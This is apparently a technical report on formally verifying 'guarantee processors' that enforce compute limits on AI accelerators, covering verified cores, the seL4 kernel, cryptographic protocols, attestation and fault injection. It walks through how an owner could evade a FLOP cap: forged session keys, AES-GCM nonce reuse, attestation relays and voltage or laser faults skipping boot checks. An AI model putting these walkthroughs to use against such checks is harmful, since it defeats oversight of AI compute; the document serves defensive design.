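Ibex uses the RISC-V instruction set, which defines what each instruction does. Microsoft extended the core into CHERIoT-Ibex, which protects memory in hardware. On an ordinary processor, a faulty program can compute a wrong address and overwrite whatever is there. On CHERIoT-Ibex, every reference to memory is a capability, which combines an address with the range it may reach and the operations it permits. Software can narrow a capability's rights but never widen them. Petrie and Aarne give a buffer overflow as an example of a flaw that an owner might exploit.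 If firmware on this core had one, the processor should stop the faulty write before it reached the FLOP count.

That protection depends on correct circuits. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) compares the core's RTL with a complete description of its instruction set written in Sail, a language designed for this purpose. It shows that if both start in the same state, the processor makes exactly the reads and writes that the description prescribes, however long the program runs.

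The method runs the Sail description alongside the circuit. When an instruction is about to finish executing, the proof tool applies the description to the processor's current state and stores the result. It then compares that result with each change the processor makes. Further proofs show that nothing changes between one instruction and the next, and that the processor never gets stuck.

The work exposed about 30 bugs, nearly all in the new capability features. Four let a program widen its own rights. One was an overflow similar to the FLOP counter's. To check that an access of *w* bytes at address *a* stayed below the top of the permitted range, *t*, the circuit compared *a* with *t* − *w*. When *t* was 0 and *w* was 4, the subtraction wrapped around to 2³² − 4, so almost any address passed.

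CHERIoT-Ibex was still an immature design, and ordinary testing would have caught some of these bugs. Plain Ibex is a fairer test of what proof adds, because its developers had already tested it extensively. The same method found two bugs in it. One was practically harmless. With the other, after a certain kind of instruction changed the memory protection settings, the processor checked the next instruction against the old ones.

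Some of the omissions matter for a guarantee processor. Ploix and colleagues did not try to complete proofs for multiplication and division, which cryptography and FLOP counting would both use. They assumed that the processor never enters debug mode, though a hostile owner would have a strong reason to put it there. They also switched off the bit-manipulation instructions. OpenTitan's version of Ibex includes these instructions, and another group has found a bug in them. Finally, they combined the separate results into the overall theorem with a written argument that was not machine-checked. The argument assumes without proof that the processor and the description begin in matching states.

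### Proving a binary on the circuit itself

A correct core will still run a faulty program as written, so *Formal Verification of Capability-Safety in the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Rosemeyer, 2025) checks a compiled program directly on the core's RTL, which removes the need to trust a compiler.

The program was a short routine from the CHERIoT operating system. It opens sealed capabilities, which a program can hold and pass on but cannot use. When the routine ends, no register may contain the authority to unseal other objects, or more of the opened object than the caller is entitled to. Rosemeyer checked all 25 ways the routine could end, which were seven ordinary paths and an error at each of 18 instructions. One check failed because, if the sealed object was shorter than 16 bytes, an instruction caused an error while a register still held a reference to the full opened object. The system's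 developers confirmed the bug.

The longest proof took about four hours, for a path of 20 clock cycles. For the six shorter paths, proof time rose by about 173 seconds with each added cycle. A small core may need millions of cycles to check a digital signature. Even if the trend stayed linear, a proof covering a million cycles would take more than five years. The method therefore suits short, critical routines, such as the code that enters and leaves a protected program, but not the whole update check.

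Other methods can handle longer programs. *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts* (Lau, 2026) describes an earlier project, Parfait, which traced a single program through millions of cycles on a simple processor. It did this by analyzing the program and processor together, so a new firmware version would need a new analysis.

### Isolation and timing

Lau's own work addresses leaks through timing. The first of its two proofs covers a processor with two RISC-V cores that share memory. Programs on the two cores must behave as if each ran on a separate machine, connected only through channels the specification allows. Because the specification lists what may pass between them, it rules out even undiscovered leaks. Before switching programs, a core must clear anything left in its caches and predictors that could affect the next program.

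This kind of isolation could keep a large, unproved workload classifier on a guarantee processor away from the signing keys. It could also let two governments run their own checking programs on one device. But Lau did not prove that these cores calculate correctly, so a core that added FLOPs wrongly could still satisfy the isolation theorem.

The second proof covers both correctness and timing for a simpler, single-core processor. Lau combined it with an automatic analysis of a compiled program for Salsa20, a cipher. The resulting theorem is that nothing an observer sees at the processor's outputs, cycle by cycle, depends on the secret data. The theorem covers only part of the RISC-V instruction set and assumes that the program's memory is read-only, so it would not apply to a device while it was replacing its own firmware. Lau excludes physical attacks from both proofs.

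### The seL4 kernel

The guarantee processor might not need an operating system if it ran only one small program, but Petrie and Aarne want it to manage encryption, updates, months of logs and several kinds of check. Without a barrier between these tasks, a fault in the network code could corrupt the FLOP count.

The seL4 kernel provides that barrier. Its proofs show that its C code is correct and, as Heiser explains in *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics* (2026), that the kernel can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability between programs. A newer version lets a designer give each program a strict time budget, such as 2 microseconds in every 10. This would help a guarantee processor that had to check results before the accelerator overwrote them. The seL4 Foundation has announced that the company Proofcraft completed the correctness proof for this version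 on RISC-V.

A team using seL4 would have to choose its configuration carefully. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that someone who downloads seL4 does not necessarily have a verified kernel, because the proofs cover only certain configurations. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025), the share of supported Arm platforms with a verified version rose from 13% to 90% in a year, and engineers added one new platform without extra proof work.

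The proofs still apply only to a single core. This need not prevent Petrie and Aarne's plan to run several processors in step, since processors that execute identical instructions look like one processor to the software. The boot code is a more serious gap, because an owner who could subvert it would not need to attack the kernel. According to seL4's list of assumptions, about 1,200 lines of boot code remain outside the current proof, though the developers once proved an earlier version against a precise specification.

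The verified kernel, seL4, also cannot run on the verified core, Ibex. seL4 separates programs with page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical ones, and Ibex does not support them. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists proofs of correct compilation for ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V, but Ibex is a 32-bit RISC-V core.

A design team could therefore use seL4 on a larger core, which would need a new hardware proof, or use CHERIoT-Ibex with the operating system designed for it. Ploix and colleagues describe earlier work on CHERI-Flute, a 64-bit core, but that work covered only the capability instructions, and only cases where those instructions succeeded. In the CHERIoT operating system, Rosemeyer fully verified only one routine and a simplified fragment of the code that switches between tasks. If the firmware were only a few thousand lines long, CHERIoT-Ibex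 would probably be the better starting point, because its hardware already limits the damage that unverified code can do.

### Joining the proofs

A complete argument would run from the firmware's source code to the circuits. Researchers have made each of the necessary joins at least once.

| Join | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Program to binary | An automatic tool shows that the compiled code does what the source code does | seL4 |
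| Binary to instruction set | A formal description gives each machine instruction an exact meaning | seL4, on formal descriptions of Arm and RISC-V |
| Instruction set to RTL | A model checker compares the circuit with the description | CHERIoT-Ibex |
| Binary directly to RTL | The proof tool follows the binary through the circuit | Rosemeyer's unsealing routine |

A join combines two proofs. Let *R* be the set of behaviours the circuit can show when it runs the firmware, *I* the set the instruction set allows for that firmware, and *S* the set the specification permits. One proof shows that *R* is contained in *I*, and the other that *I* is contained in *S*. Provided *I* is the same set in both proofs, *R* is contained in *S*, so the circuit never does anything the specification forbids.

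Ploix and colleagues had to alter the Sail description to use it, and they acknowledge that they proved conformity with their own version. One change concerned a breakpoint instruction. After it runs, the RISC-V standard allows a certain register to hold either zero or the instruction's address, but the original description allowed only the address. If the firmware engineers used the original to prove that their error log always records where a breakpoint occurred, the log would be wrong on a chip that stores zero, even though neither proof contained a mistake.

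Another change affected memory protection. When a four-byte access crosses a four-byte boundary, Ibex splits it into two requests and checks each separately. The standard allows this, but the original description checked the access as a whole. If a protected region began halfway through a write, software proved correct against the original description could rely on the whole write failing. Ibex might instead write the first half and refuse the second, leaving a stored number half old and half new.

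The proofs' assumptions about other devices can also conflict with the design. The seL4 proof assumes that no device misuses direct memory access to overwrite the kernel. Ploix and colleagues note that a faulty device could break one of their assumptions by writing invalid capabilities to memory. Yet Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to use direct memory access to read the accelerator's data, and the hardware that fetches the data has to write it somewhere. Engineers could give that hardware its own buffer and prove that a small filter keeps it out of the rest of the memory.

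Secrecy can be lost even if both sides use the same description, because an instruction set defines the result of a multiplication but not how long it takes. Lau gives the example of a multiplier that finishes early when either number is zero. Its answers are always correct, but someone who times it may learn something about a secret key. Ploix and colleagues report that their method could not have detected a timing leak that another group found in CHERIoT-Ibex.

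Lau avoids such mismatches by doing the hardware and software proofs in a single proof assistant, Rocq, with one shared description of the instruction set and its permitted leaks. The final theorem is stated only in terms of the program and the circuit, so an error in the shared description cannot make it false. The remaining unproved step is a 200-line program that converts the design into a standard hardware language.

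Joining seL4 to a verified core would take more work because the kernel and hardware verification communities use different proof tools. Sail could help because it can generate instruction set definitions for Isabelle, the proof assistant used to verify seL4, and now also for hardware model checkers. The two teams would still need to agree on one version of the Sail description.

### How much a small core could check

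Nvidia rates its Blackwell B200 chip at about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so the 1/192 target is about 23 trillion per second. A core like Ibex, running at 100 million cycles per second, would be more than 200,000 times too slow.

Even merging FLOP logs would take up much of the core's time. In a cluster of 16,000 accelerators, each log has at least 16,000 entries. If a 100 MHz core needed 50 cycles to compare two entries and keep the larger count, merging two logs would take 8 milliseconds. The core could then do 125 merges per second, but accelerators may exchange data far more often than that. The designers could attach one log to a large group of transfers, or build a dedicated circuit for merging. Such a circuit would be a good candidate for proof, since it only has to match names and choose the larger of two numbers.

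The core could still usefully recheck some matrix products with Freivalds' algorithm. At ten cycles per multiplication, one round on matrices with 10,000 rows and columns would take 30 seconds. A B200 could compute about 67,500 products of that size in that time. A round misses an error at most half the time, so if the core picked one of these products at random to check, it would catch a given false product with a probability of at least one in 135,000.

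Across a cluster of 16,000 chips, an owner's chance of escaping detection would still fall to 0.5% after about 715,000 false products, which is about 45 per chip, or a fiftieth of a second of work. The check would need a trustworthy copy of at least 300 MB of data for each product, because the accelerator would overwrite the originals long before the core finished.

Designers could connect a fast, unverified arithmetic unit to CHERIoT-Ibex by making it appear to the core as a block of memory. The core's proof allows memory to return any ordinary data, so a wrong answer from the unit would not invalidate the theorem about the core. But the proof assumes that memory grants each request and returns each response within ten cycles, so the unit would have to accept a job immediately and let the core read the answer later. The unit should also have no way to write to the core's own memory.

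The core could test the unit by mixing in problems with known answers. This would soon reveal random faults. A deliberate backdoor might detect the test problems, so they would have to look just like real work.

### Prototypes and the cost of proof

Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power use at high resolution from outside, but they describe no verified component in it. For the later work on recording computations, they suggest building a prototype on a programmable network card or an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, and postponing security and auditability. This is a sensible way to test whether the measurements work, but code written for such a prototype may be hard to prove correct afterwards, and the team should expect to rewrite the critical parts.

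A guarantee processor could at least start with a verified core. The non-profit company lowRISC uses CHERIoT-Ibex in Sonata, a development board for embedded systems. Open-source tools can also turn Lau's second processor into a working FPGA configuration, though Lau has not yet built it into a complete system.

Heiser reports that the seL4 correctness proof took 11 person-years, not counting the reusable tools. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, puts the total effort at about 25 person-years, including design, programming and documentation. The proof was 200,000 lines long and covered about 8,500 lines of C. Heiser argues that the effort was no greater than for conventional high-assurance software, which has no comparable guarantee.

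Guarantee firmware could be much smaller than seL4. Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If the start-up code, update check and FLOP counter together came to 850 lines, a tenth of seL4, with a specification a tenth as long, verification would take about six person-weeks under the square rule, or 1.1 person-years if effort grew in proportion to size. The higher figure is more realistic for a new team, which would also have to model the interlock, but it is still only about a tenth of Petrie and Aarne's lowest estimate for designing the guarantee processor.

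Extending a hardware proof can also take fairly little work. Lau's two-core design with caches has 2,850 lines of hardware code and 17,750 lines of proof, or about six lines of proof per line of hardware code. Adding a better branch predictor, which guesses what the program will do next, took about a day and required no change to the specification or the main proof. Adding the caches took three to four weeks. These figures come from a specialist who had already developed the method, so they reflect the work of changing a verified design rather than starting one.

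AI is likely to reduce the proof effort further. Zhang (2026) calls the human effort behind large proofs prohibitively high and applies language models to seL4's proofs. AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs in days or weeks, so estimates based on the person-years spent on seL4 are probably too high for new projects.

People would then spend a larger share of their work on the specification. Lau's isolation theorem rests on a specification of about 280 lines, which rival governments' experts could read together in a few days. They would also have to examine the hardware models and the assumptions made wherever two parts of the system meet, because an AI system could produce a correct proof about a machine that differs from the real one.

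## Cryptography and attestation between guarantee processors

A verified core and kernel can protect one device's work, but a FLOP cap depends on thousands of devices that exchange logs over the owner's cables. The devices need to encrypt the data to keep it private, and to confirm that each log came from a genuine guarantee processor and that nobody altered it on the way.

Cryptographic protection between guarantee processors depends on three claims: the algorithm is hard to break, the code computes it correctly, and the protocol (the sequence of messages the devices exchange) achieves its goal. Engineers can prove that the code is correct, and they can prove that the protocol works if they assume perfect cryptography. But nobody has proved that any practical cipher or signature scheme is hard to break, so cryptographers trust those that experts have tried for years to break without success.

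### HAWK and the limits of correct code

HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, survived two years of expert review while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering it as a standard. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists it among the remaining schemes.

The scheme's security depended on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *HAWK* (van Gent and Pulles, 2025) had shown that an attacker who knew an extra symmetry of the lattice could halve the scheme's security in bits, but nobody had shown how to find one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview did so and developed a working attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

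*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) uses the symmetry to recover a secret key for HAWK-256, a small version meant as a target for cryptographers, in a few hours on one server. For HAWK-512, a version meant for real use, it estimates that an attack now takes 2¹⁰⁸ operations instead of 2¹⁵⁰, which is about four trillion times fewer but still impractical. HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme on 29 July 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they considered doubling the parameters, but this would have made HAWK uncompetitive. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no real system at risk.

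A perfect proof of HAWK's code would not have prevented the attack. The attack program tested a recovered key by signing a message with it and checking the signature with the reference code. The code correctly accepted the signature, because it met the mathematical definition of a valid one.

Such a weakness would be most serious in a guarantee processor's permanent start-up code, because nobody could replace the algorithm. Designers could make that code require two signatures from unrelated schemes, so that an attacker would have to break both.

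Petrie and Aarne would encrypt traffic with AES, which is much older and better studied. Mythos Preview also sped up an attack on AES-128 by a factor of 200 to 800, but only against a version with seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling. The attacker would have to choose 2¹⁰⁵ blocks and obtain their encryptions, and a 900 GB/s link would take about 23 trillion years to carry that many blocks. Petrie and Aarne's estimates assume AES-256, which has 14 rounds.

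### What verified cryptographic code leaves out

According to PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM*, engineers should check that low-level cryptographic code is safe, gives correct results and leaks nothing through its timing. "Safe" here means the code never does anything its language leaves undefined, such as reading outside an array.

HACL*, a library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux, has proofs of safety and correctness. Researchers wrote about 245,000 lines in F*, a language with built-in support for proofs, and a compiler translated them into about 135,000 lines of ordinary code. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that in nine years the developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in some 1,800 lines of unverified C, such as the code that handles different processors' byte orders.

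Newer projects cover two US standards designed to resist quantum computers: ML-KEM, which lets two devices agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, a signature scheme. Amazon's cloud division AWS (2026), Apple, and Bhargavan's company Cryspen have all published verified code for these standards, but the proofs cover different properties.

| Code | What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
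| AWS's C code | Memory and type safety | Whether the results are correct |
| AWS's assembly code | Memory safety, correct results and constant timing | The C code around it |
| Apple's corecrypto | Agreement with the published standards | Errors introduced by the compiler |
| Cryspen's libcrux | Safety and correct results in many core modules | Other modules, the compiler and the compiled program's timing |

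These proofs find errors. Apple's work exposed a missing step in early ML-DSA code that could produce wrong results in rare cases. Ordinary testing would probably not have found it, according to Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026). Verified code can also be fast. *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* reports that AWS's ML-KEM code runs at least twice as fast as earlier versions on Amazon's own processors.

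However, a user can easily mistake a partly verified library for a fully verified one. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant in ML-KEM and a faulty definition of multiplication that invalidated the proofs built on it. But Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software (2026), tested the 15 most widely deployed post-quantum implementations and found only two departures from the standards and no security vulnerabilities.

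The strongest of these proofs might not be usable for a guarantee processor. A RISC-V core such as Ibex cannot run assembly code written for Arm, so it would need the C version. A compiler can turn constant-time C into a program whose timing depends on a secret, so engineers would have to check the compiled program on the actual circuit, as Lau did for Salsa20.

*Completing the Chain* (2026) presents verified code for XMSS, a hash-based signature scheme, and links it to a machine-checked proof of the scheme's security. The proof still depends on the assumption that the hash function is hard to break. Signers must also never reuse a one-time key, so they need a reliable record of the keys they have used.

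### Forming an encrypted cluster

Petrie and Aarne sketch a protocol that guarantee processors could use to set up encrypted links. It has seven steps:

1. A declared network plan lists every permitted pair of sender and receiver, with a unique identifier for each device.
2. Each guarantee processor works out from the plan which devices it must send data to.
3. It obtains their public keys, either from an outside authority that also issues a certificate of approval, or from a table on the device.
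4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it.
6. Each recipient decrypts the session keys it receives and can check that the authority approved their senders.
7. It loads the approved keys into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

Public-key encryption is slow, so the devices use it only to share session keys. They encrypt the data itself with AES-GCM, which also attaches a tag to each message so that the recipient can detect changes. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's 900 GB/s links would take about 3% of the chip's computing power.

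### The missing signature

Researchers usually test a protocol against an imaginary attacker, called the Dolev–Yao attacker, who controls the whole network. The attacker can read, delete, replay and redirect any message, and can build new messages from anything already seen, but cannot break a cipher or guess or steal a key. The model suits guarantee processors because the owner controls the network.

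Messages in this model are symbolic expressions, not strings of bits. *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (2025) gives this rule for public-key encryption:

dec(enc(*p*, pk(*sk*)), *sk*) = *p*

Anyone who holds the secret key *sk* can recover the message *p* from its encryption under the matching public key, pk(*sk*). No other rule lets anyone decrypt it. Programs such as Tamarin and ProVerif check every way the attacker could combine messages, across any number of simultaneous runs. If they finish, they usually return either a proof that the protocol has the desired property or a step-by-step attack.

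The cluster protocol needs two properties, secrecy and authentication. Secrecy means that only approved recipients learn a device's session key. Authentication means that if device B accepts a session key as device A's, then A generated that key and sent it to B.

The seven steps provide secrecy if A has the correct public keys and every approved recipient is honest. They do not provide authentication, because they do not say that the sender signs its session key. A formal analysis of the steps as written would report an attack like this:

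1. The attacker obtains B's public key, which is not secret.
2. The attacker invents a session key, encrypts it for B and sends it under A's name.
3. B decrypts the key and loads it as A's.
4. The attacker sends data encrypted with that key, and B accepts the data as A's.

A might even be switched off. The protocol therefore lacks even weak agreement, a property Sardar (2025) defines following the computer scientist Gavin Lowe. Weak agreement requires that if one party completes a run apparently with another, the other must have been running the protocol, apparently with the first. The authority's certificate shows that A may send data to B, but it does not prevent the attack. The authority issues it before A generates the session key, so it cannot authenticate that key.

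An owner could use this gap to evade a FLOP cap. The owner could train a model on accelerators without guarantee processors, then send it to B under A's name with a log showing zero FLOPs, and B would sign a false total.

To fix this, A signs a short statement, then encrypts the statement and signature together for B. The statement needs several parts, each of which blocks a different attack.

| Part of the signed statement | Attack it prevents |
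|---|---|
| A's name and the session key | The attacker substitutes an invented key |
| B's name | A dishonest device that received A's key re-encrypts the signed statement for B, although A never meant B to have it |
| A random number that B has just chosen | The attacker replays a statement from an earlier run |

The repaired protocol has a short proof. Only A can produce A's signature, and A signs only session keys that it generated itself. The signed statement names B, so the key is meant for B. It also contains B's new random number, so A must have signed it during the current run.

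Petrie and Aarne include authenticated communication in their requirements, so they probably intended some protection of this kind. Their sketch also doesn't specify whether the authority's certificate covers the public keys that the authority supplies. If it doesn't, an attacker could replace B's public key with their own and read A's session key, which would break secrecy as well.

### One key for each sender

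AI accelerators often send the same data to many others, so Petrie and Aarne give each sender one session key for all its recipients. Because AES-GCM uses the same key to create and check an authentication tag, any recipient can forge messages from the sender.

Suppose 1,000 devices all exchange data with one another, and each holds the session keys of all the others. An attacker who extracted the keys from one device could read or forge traffic on all 999,000 one-way links. If every link had its own key, the attacker could do this only on the 1,998 links to and from that device (0.2% of the total), but a switch could no longer copy one encrypted message to many recipients.

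Signing the session key does not solve this problem, because the compromised device received the key legitimately. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally use its private key to sign a hash of its recent messages. A recipient could detect a forgery by comparing that hash with the messages it received, though the designers would have to allow for lost messages.

At 128 GB/s, a one-second interval between signatures is long enough to send 128 GB of forged data, or about a fifth of DeepSeek-V3's weights at one byte per parameter. The recipient would have to hold the data until the signature arrived, or be able to discard everything it had computed from the data. The signatures also don't stop the compromised device from reading other devices' messages.

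Some network switches add up results from many accelerators as the data passes through. A switch cannot do this with encrypted data, so Petrie and Aarne would make such switches part of the flexHEG system, with keys of their own. Each switch would then need the same protection as a guarantee processor.

### Why a nonce must never repeat

AES-GCM needs a nonce, a number that must be different for every message encrypted with the same key. The cipher turns the key and the nonce into a stream of random-looking bits, *S*. The sender encrypts the message, *P*, by computing *C* = *P* ⊕ *S*, where ⊕ (exclusive-or) gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match.

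If a second message, *P′*, has the same nonce, it also has the same *S*. Then

*C* ⊕ *C′* = (*P* ⊕ *S*) ⊕ (*P′* ⊕ *S*) = *P* ⊕ *P′*.

The stream cancels out, so an attacker who knows one of the messages can read the other without the key.

A repeated nonce also makes forgery possible. For a message that fills one 128-bit block, with no additional data, the tag is

*T* = *C*·*H*² ⊕ *L*·*H* ⊕ *M*,

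where *H* is a secret number derived from the key, *L* encodes the message's length, and *M* depends on the key and the nonce. If two such messages have the same nonce, *L*·*H* and *M* cancel, leaving

*T* ⊕ *T′* = (*C* ⊕ *C′*)·*H*².

The attacker can see everything in this equation except *H*. In the arithmetic that AES-GCM uses, the equation has exactly one solution for *H* if the two encrypted messages differ. An attacker who knows *H* can alter later messages under the same key, for example to lower the FLOP counts in a log, and give them valid tags.

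The simplest way to avoid repeating a nonce is to use a counter. If *nᵢ* is the nonce of the *i*-th message under a key, engineers would have to prove that *nᵢ* < *nⱼ* whenever *i* < *j*. To do so, they would have to show that the counter rises after every message, that encryption stops when the counter reaches its maximum, and that the counter returns to zero only when the device loads a new key. This requirement is stricter than the one for the FLOP counter, which may stay the same.

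However, the overflow problem is the same. One bug Kobeissi describes, a counter overflow in hpke-rs, caused nonces to repeat. *GHSA-G433-PQ76-6CMF* (CVE Reports, 2026) gives the counter's size as 32 bits. A guarantee processor that sent 4 KB messages at 128 GB/s would exhaust such a counter in about 2.25 minutes. A 96-bit counter, the usual size for AES-GCM, would last about 80 trillion years.

Petrie and Aarne's choice of one key per sender helps prevent nonce reuse, because only one device chooses the nonces for each key. But if a faulty random-number generator produced the same session key after a restart, the counter would start again at zero and repeat nonces already used with that key.

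A typical symbolic analysis would miss a repeated nonce because it treats encryption as perfect. The proof of the firmware or the encryption circuit should therefore show that nonces never repeat. *The Secrets Must Not Flow* describes how to prove that the code follows the protocol model, so that the properties proved for the model also hold for the code.

### Formal analyses of attestation protocols

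A device that joins a cluster or reports to a regulator also has to show that it is genuine and runs approved firmware. Nvidia's GPUs can already do this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study without a formal proof, explains that each GPU uses a secret fixed in its hardware and measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its attestation reports. A chain of five certificates connects that key to Nvidia. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Blackwell chips also encrypt NVLink traffic between GPUs and release the session keys only after attestation succeeds.

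AMD, Intel, Nvidia and other companies support SPDM, a standard that lets hardware components attest to one another. Cremers, Dax and Naska modelled the modes of SPDM 1.2 separately in *Formal Analysis of SPDM*. When they later modelled the modes together in Tamarin, they found an attack that crossed from one mode to another and broke authentication. The standard's developers have since fixed the flaw. Petrie and Aarne's protocol has two versions of its key lookup, so an analysis of it should include devices that support both.

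Other work has examined the secure environments in which cloud customers run programs on someone else's computer. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) used Tamarin to check nearly 100 properties of AMD's software interface and found several attacks. For Intel's equivalent, TDX, *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) cites earlier ProVerif models of attestation and extends formal verification to memory confidentiality and integrity.

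The most serious recent findings concern attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol that protects most web traffic. Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues analysed a draft standard in ProVerif and found that it broke TLS's check on the server's identity, so an attacker could divert the client to a different server (*Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, 2025). Sardar, Moustafa and Aura describe the same kind of attack on Intel's RA-TLS (*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, 2026).

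*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) assumes that these diversion attacks have been fixed and examines seven ways to tie attestation evidence to a TLS connection during setup. Analysis with ProVerif showed that all seven let an attacker make the client accept evidence from the wrong machine, provided the attacker first learns the temporary private key that the evidence attests to. One resulting vulnerability, published in March 2026, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The developers withdrew the draft in July.

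Sardar and colleagues recommend sending attestation evidence after the connection is established and tying it to a secret that only the two endpoints share. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a system that also blocks the client's outgoing data until the attestation check succeeds. Protocol designers have begun to include formal models from the start. *PRA-TLS* (2026), for example, comes with a Tamarin model.

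The same weakness could undermine an arms-control agreement. If a foreign inspector asked a data centre for evidence of compliance, the owner might forward the request to a compliant cluster elsewhere and return its answer. The evidence would be genuine but would describe the wrong machines. The evidence should therefore identify the devices and be tied to the inspector's connection. The guarantee processor should also generate the temporary key for that connection itself, because the owner could read a key generated on an ordinary server.

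### Keeping the device's key secret

Even with these repairs, a proof of authentication must assume that the device's long-term signing key stays secret. Sardar and colleagues let their attacker learn temporary keys, but an attacker who also had the long-term key could forge attestation reports.

If a key is predictable, an attacker may be able to guess it instead of stealing it. Sardar and colleagues cite a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could make them return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. An attestation report can show which key a program uses, but not whether the program generated it from good random numbers. Owners might also extract keys physically, as in WireTap, an attack on Intel's SGX that *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites.

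An owner with one device's signing key could imitate a compliant guarantee processor in software. This might be enough to evade a compute limit without defeating tens of thousands of chips. The imitation could send genuine devices a model trained elsewhere, along with a signed log showing almost no computation.

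## Fault injection against verified code

Fault injection means physically disturbing a running chip so that it briefly computes wrongly. An owner could use it to make a guarantee processor sign a false statement without stealing its key. This can work even if engineers have proved the firmware and circuits correct, because those proofs assume that the chip always behaves as designed.

### One wrong branch

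A simplified program for checking firmware at start-up shows how a correct proof can coexist with a successful attack:

1. Set *ok* to false.
2. Compute the hash of the firmware.
3. If the signature is valid for that hash, set *ok* to true.
4. If *ok* is false, stop.
5. Start the firmware.

The theorem is that the device never starts firmware without a valid signature. To prove it, suppose the signature is invalid. Line 1 sets *ok* to false and line 3 leaves it false, so the processor stops at line 4 and never reaches line 5.

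Suppose a fault makes the processor skip line 4. The hash is correct, the signature check has rightly failed and *ok* is false, but the processor goes on to line 5 and starts the firmware. The only step of the proof that no longer applies is the claim that the processor stops at line 4 when *ok* is false. That claim relies on the instruction set's definition of a branch, which the chip did not follow for one instruction.

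According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common physical attack on Secure Boot is a voltage fault during the signature check. An owner could aim the same kind of fault at the code that compares a FLOP count with its limit.

### Equipment and cost

The three main classes of fault differ in how close the attacker must get to the chip. An attacker causes a voltage fault by disturbing the chip's power supply, which the owner of a data centre controls. An electromagnetic fault comes from a pulse in a small coil near the chip and affects a limited area. A laser fault can be even more precise, but the attacker must first expose the silicon, which an inspector might notice.

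The security company Fraktal says laser fault injection equipment used to cost hundreds of thousands of euros, and has published a design that costs less than €500 to build (*Fraktal Unveils a Low-Cost Open Source Raspberry Pi Pico-Powered Laser Fault Injection*). The skilled work of finding a useful fault may now cost more than the tools. An owner with thousands of identical chips has to do most of that work only once.

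### The RP2350 challenge

Petrie and Aarne cite a public contest as evidence of the danger from such faults. Contestants attacked the RP2350, a microcontroller (a small computer on one chip) that costs about a dollar. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* recounts that the company launched the chip in August 2024 and offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from a locked one. Nobody succeeded within a month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It then received four valid entries and paid the full $20,000 for each. Hextree, a team the company had commissioned to test the chip, found a fifth attack.

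The designers had prepared for fault attacks. Detectors halted the chip if they sensed a disturbance in its supply voltage. A small coprocessor checked that security steps happened in the right order and added random delays to make faults harder to time. When the chip read its security settings at start-up, it also read a known test value, which a power fault was supposed to corrupt.

One winning entry read stored bits with an ion beam, without relying on faults. The other four attacks each broke a different assumption.

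| Class and target | Faults needed | Assumption that failed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage, security settings | One | A power fault would corrupt the test value | Disabled cores and debugging features came back |
| Voltage, restart routine | One | An earlier routine had already checked the request | The chip ran unsigned code |
| Laser, signature check | One | The hash covered the firmware about to run | The chip ran unsigned firmware |
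| Electromagnetic, memory locks | Two | Nobody could easily cause two well-timed faults | Protected memory became readable |

An ordinary proof of the start-up code would not have ruled out any of these attacks, because each made the chip do something the proof assumes it cannot do. In the laser attack, even the signature check worked correctly, but it checked a genuine signature on genuine firmware while the chip was set to run different firmware.

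The second attack shows how easily engineers can leave a gap when they add protection by hand. The chip's engineers had hardened the routine that accepted restart requests, but the routine that carried them out did not check its inputs, and skipping one instruction there was enough for the attack to succeed. The detectors could also miss faults. According to the slides for *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), the designers had tuned them for the chip's normal clock, but part of the start-up code ran on a slower one. The detectors also measured only certain places on the chip, so they could miss an electromagnetic fault elsewhere.

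Afterwards, Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how well the detectors worked, how hard it was to cause several faults reliably, and how much a laser attack cost. The attacks were still not easy to develop. Marius Muench, who found the restart attack, described months of work with many dead ends.

Raspberry Pi fixed all four fault attacks about a year after the launch, but it had to change the chip's wiring layers to do so, as its *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* explains. It could not fix some of them on chips already sold. If a guarantee processor had a similar flaw in its permanent start-up code, the parties to a treaty might have to replace every device.

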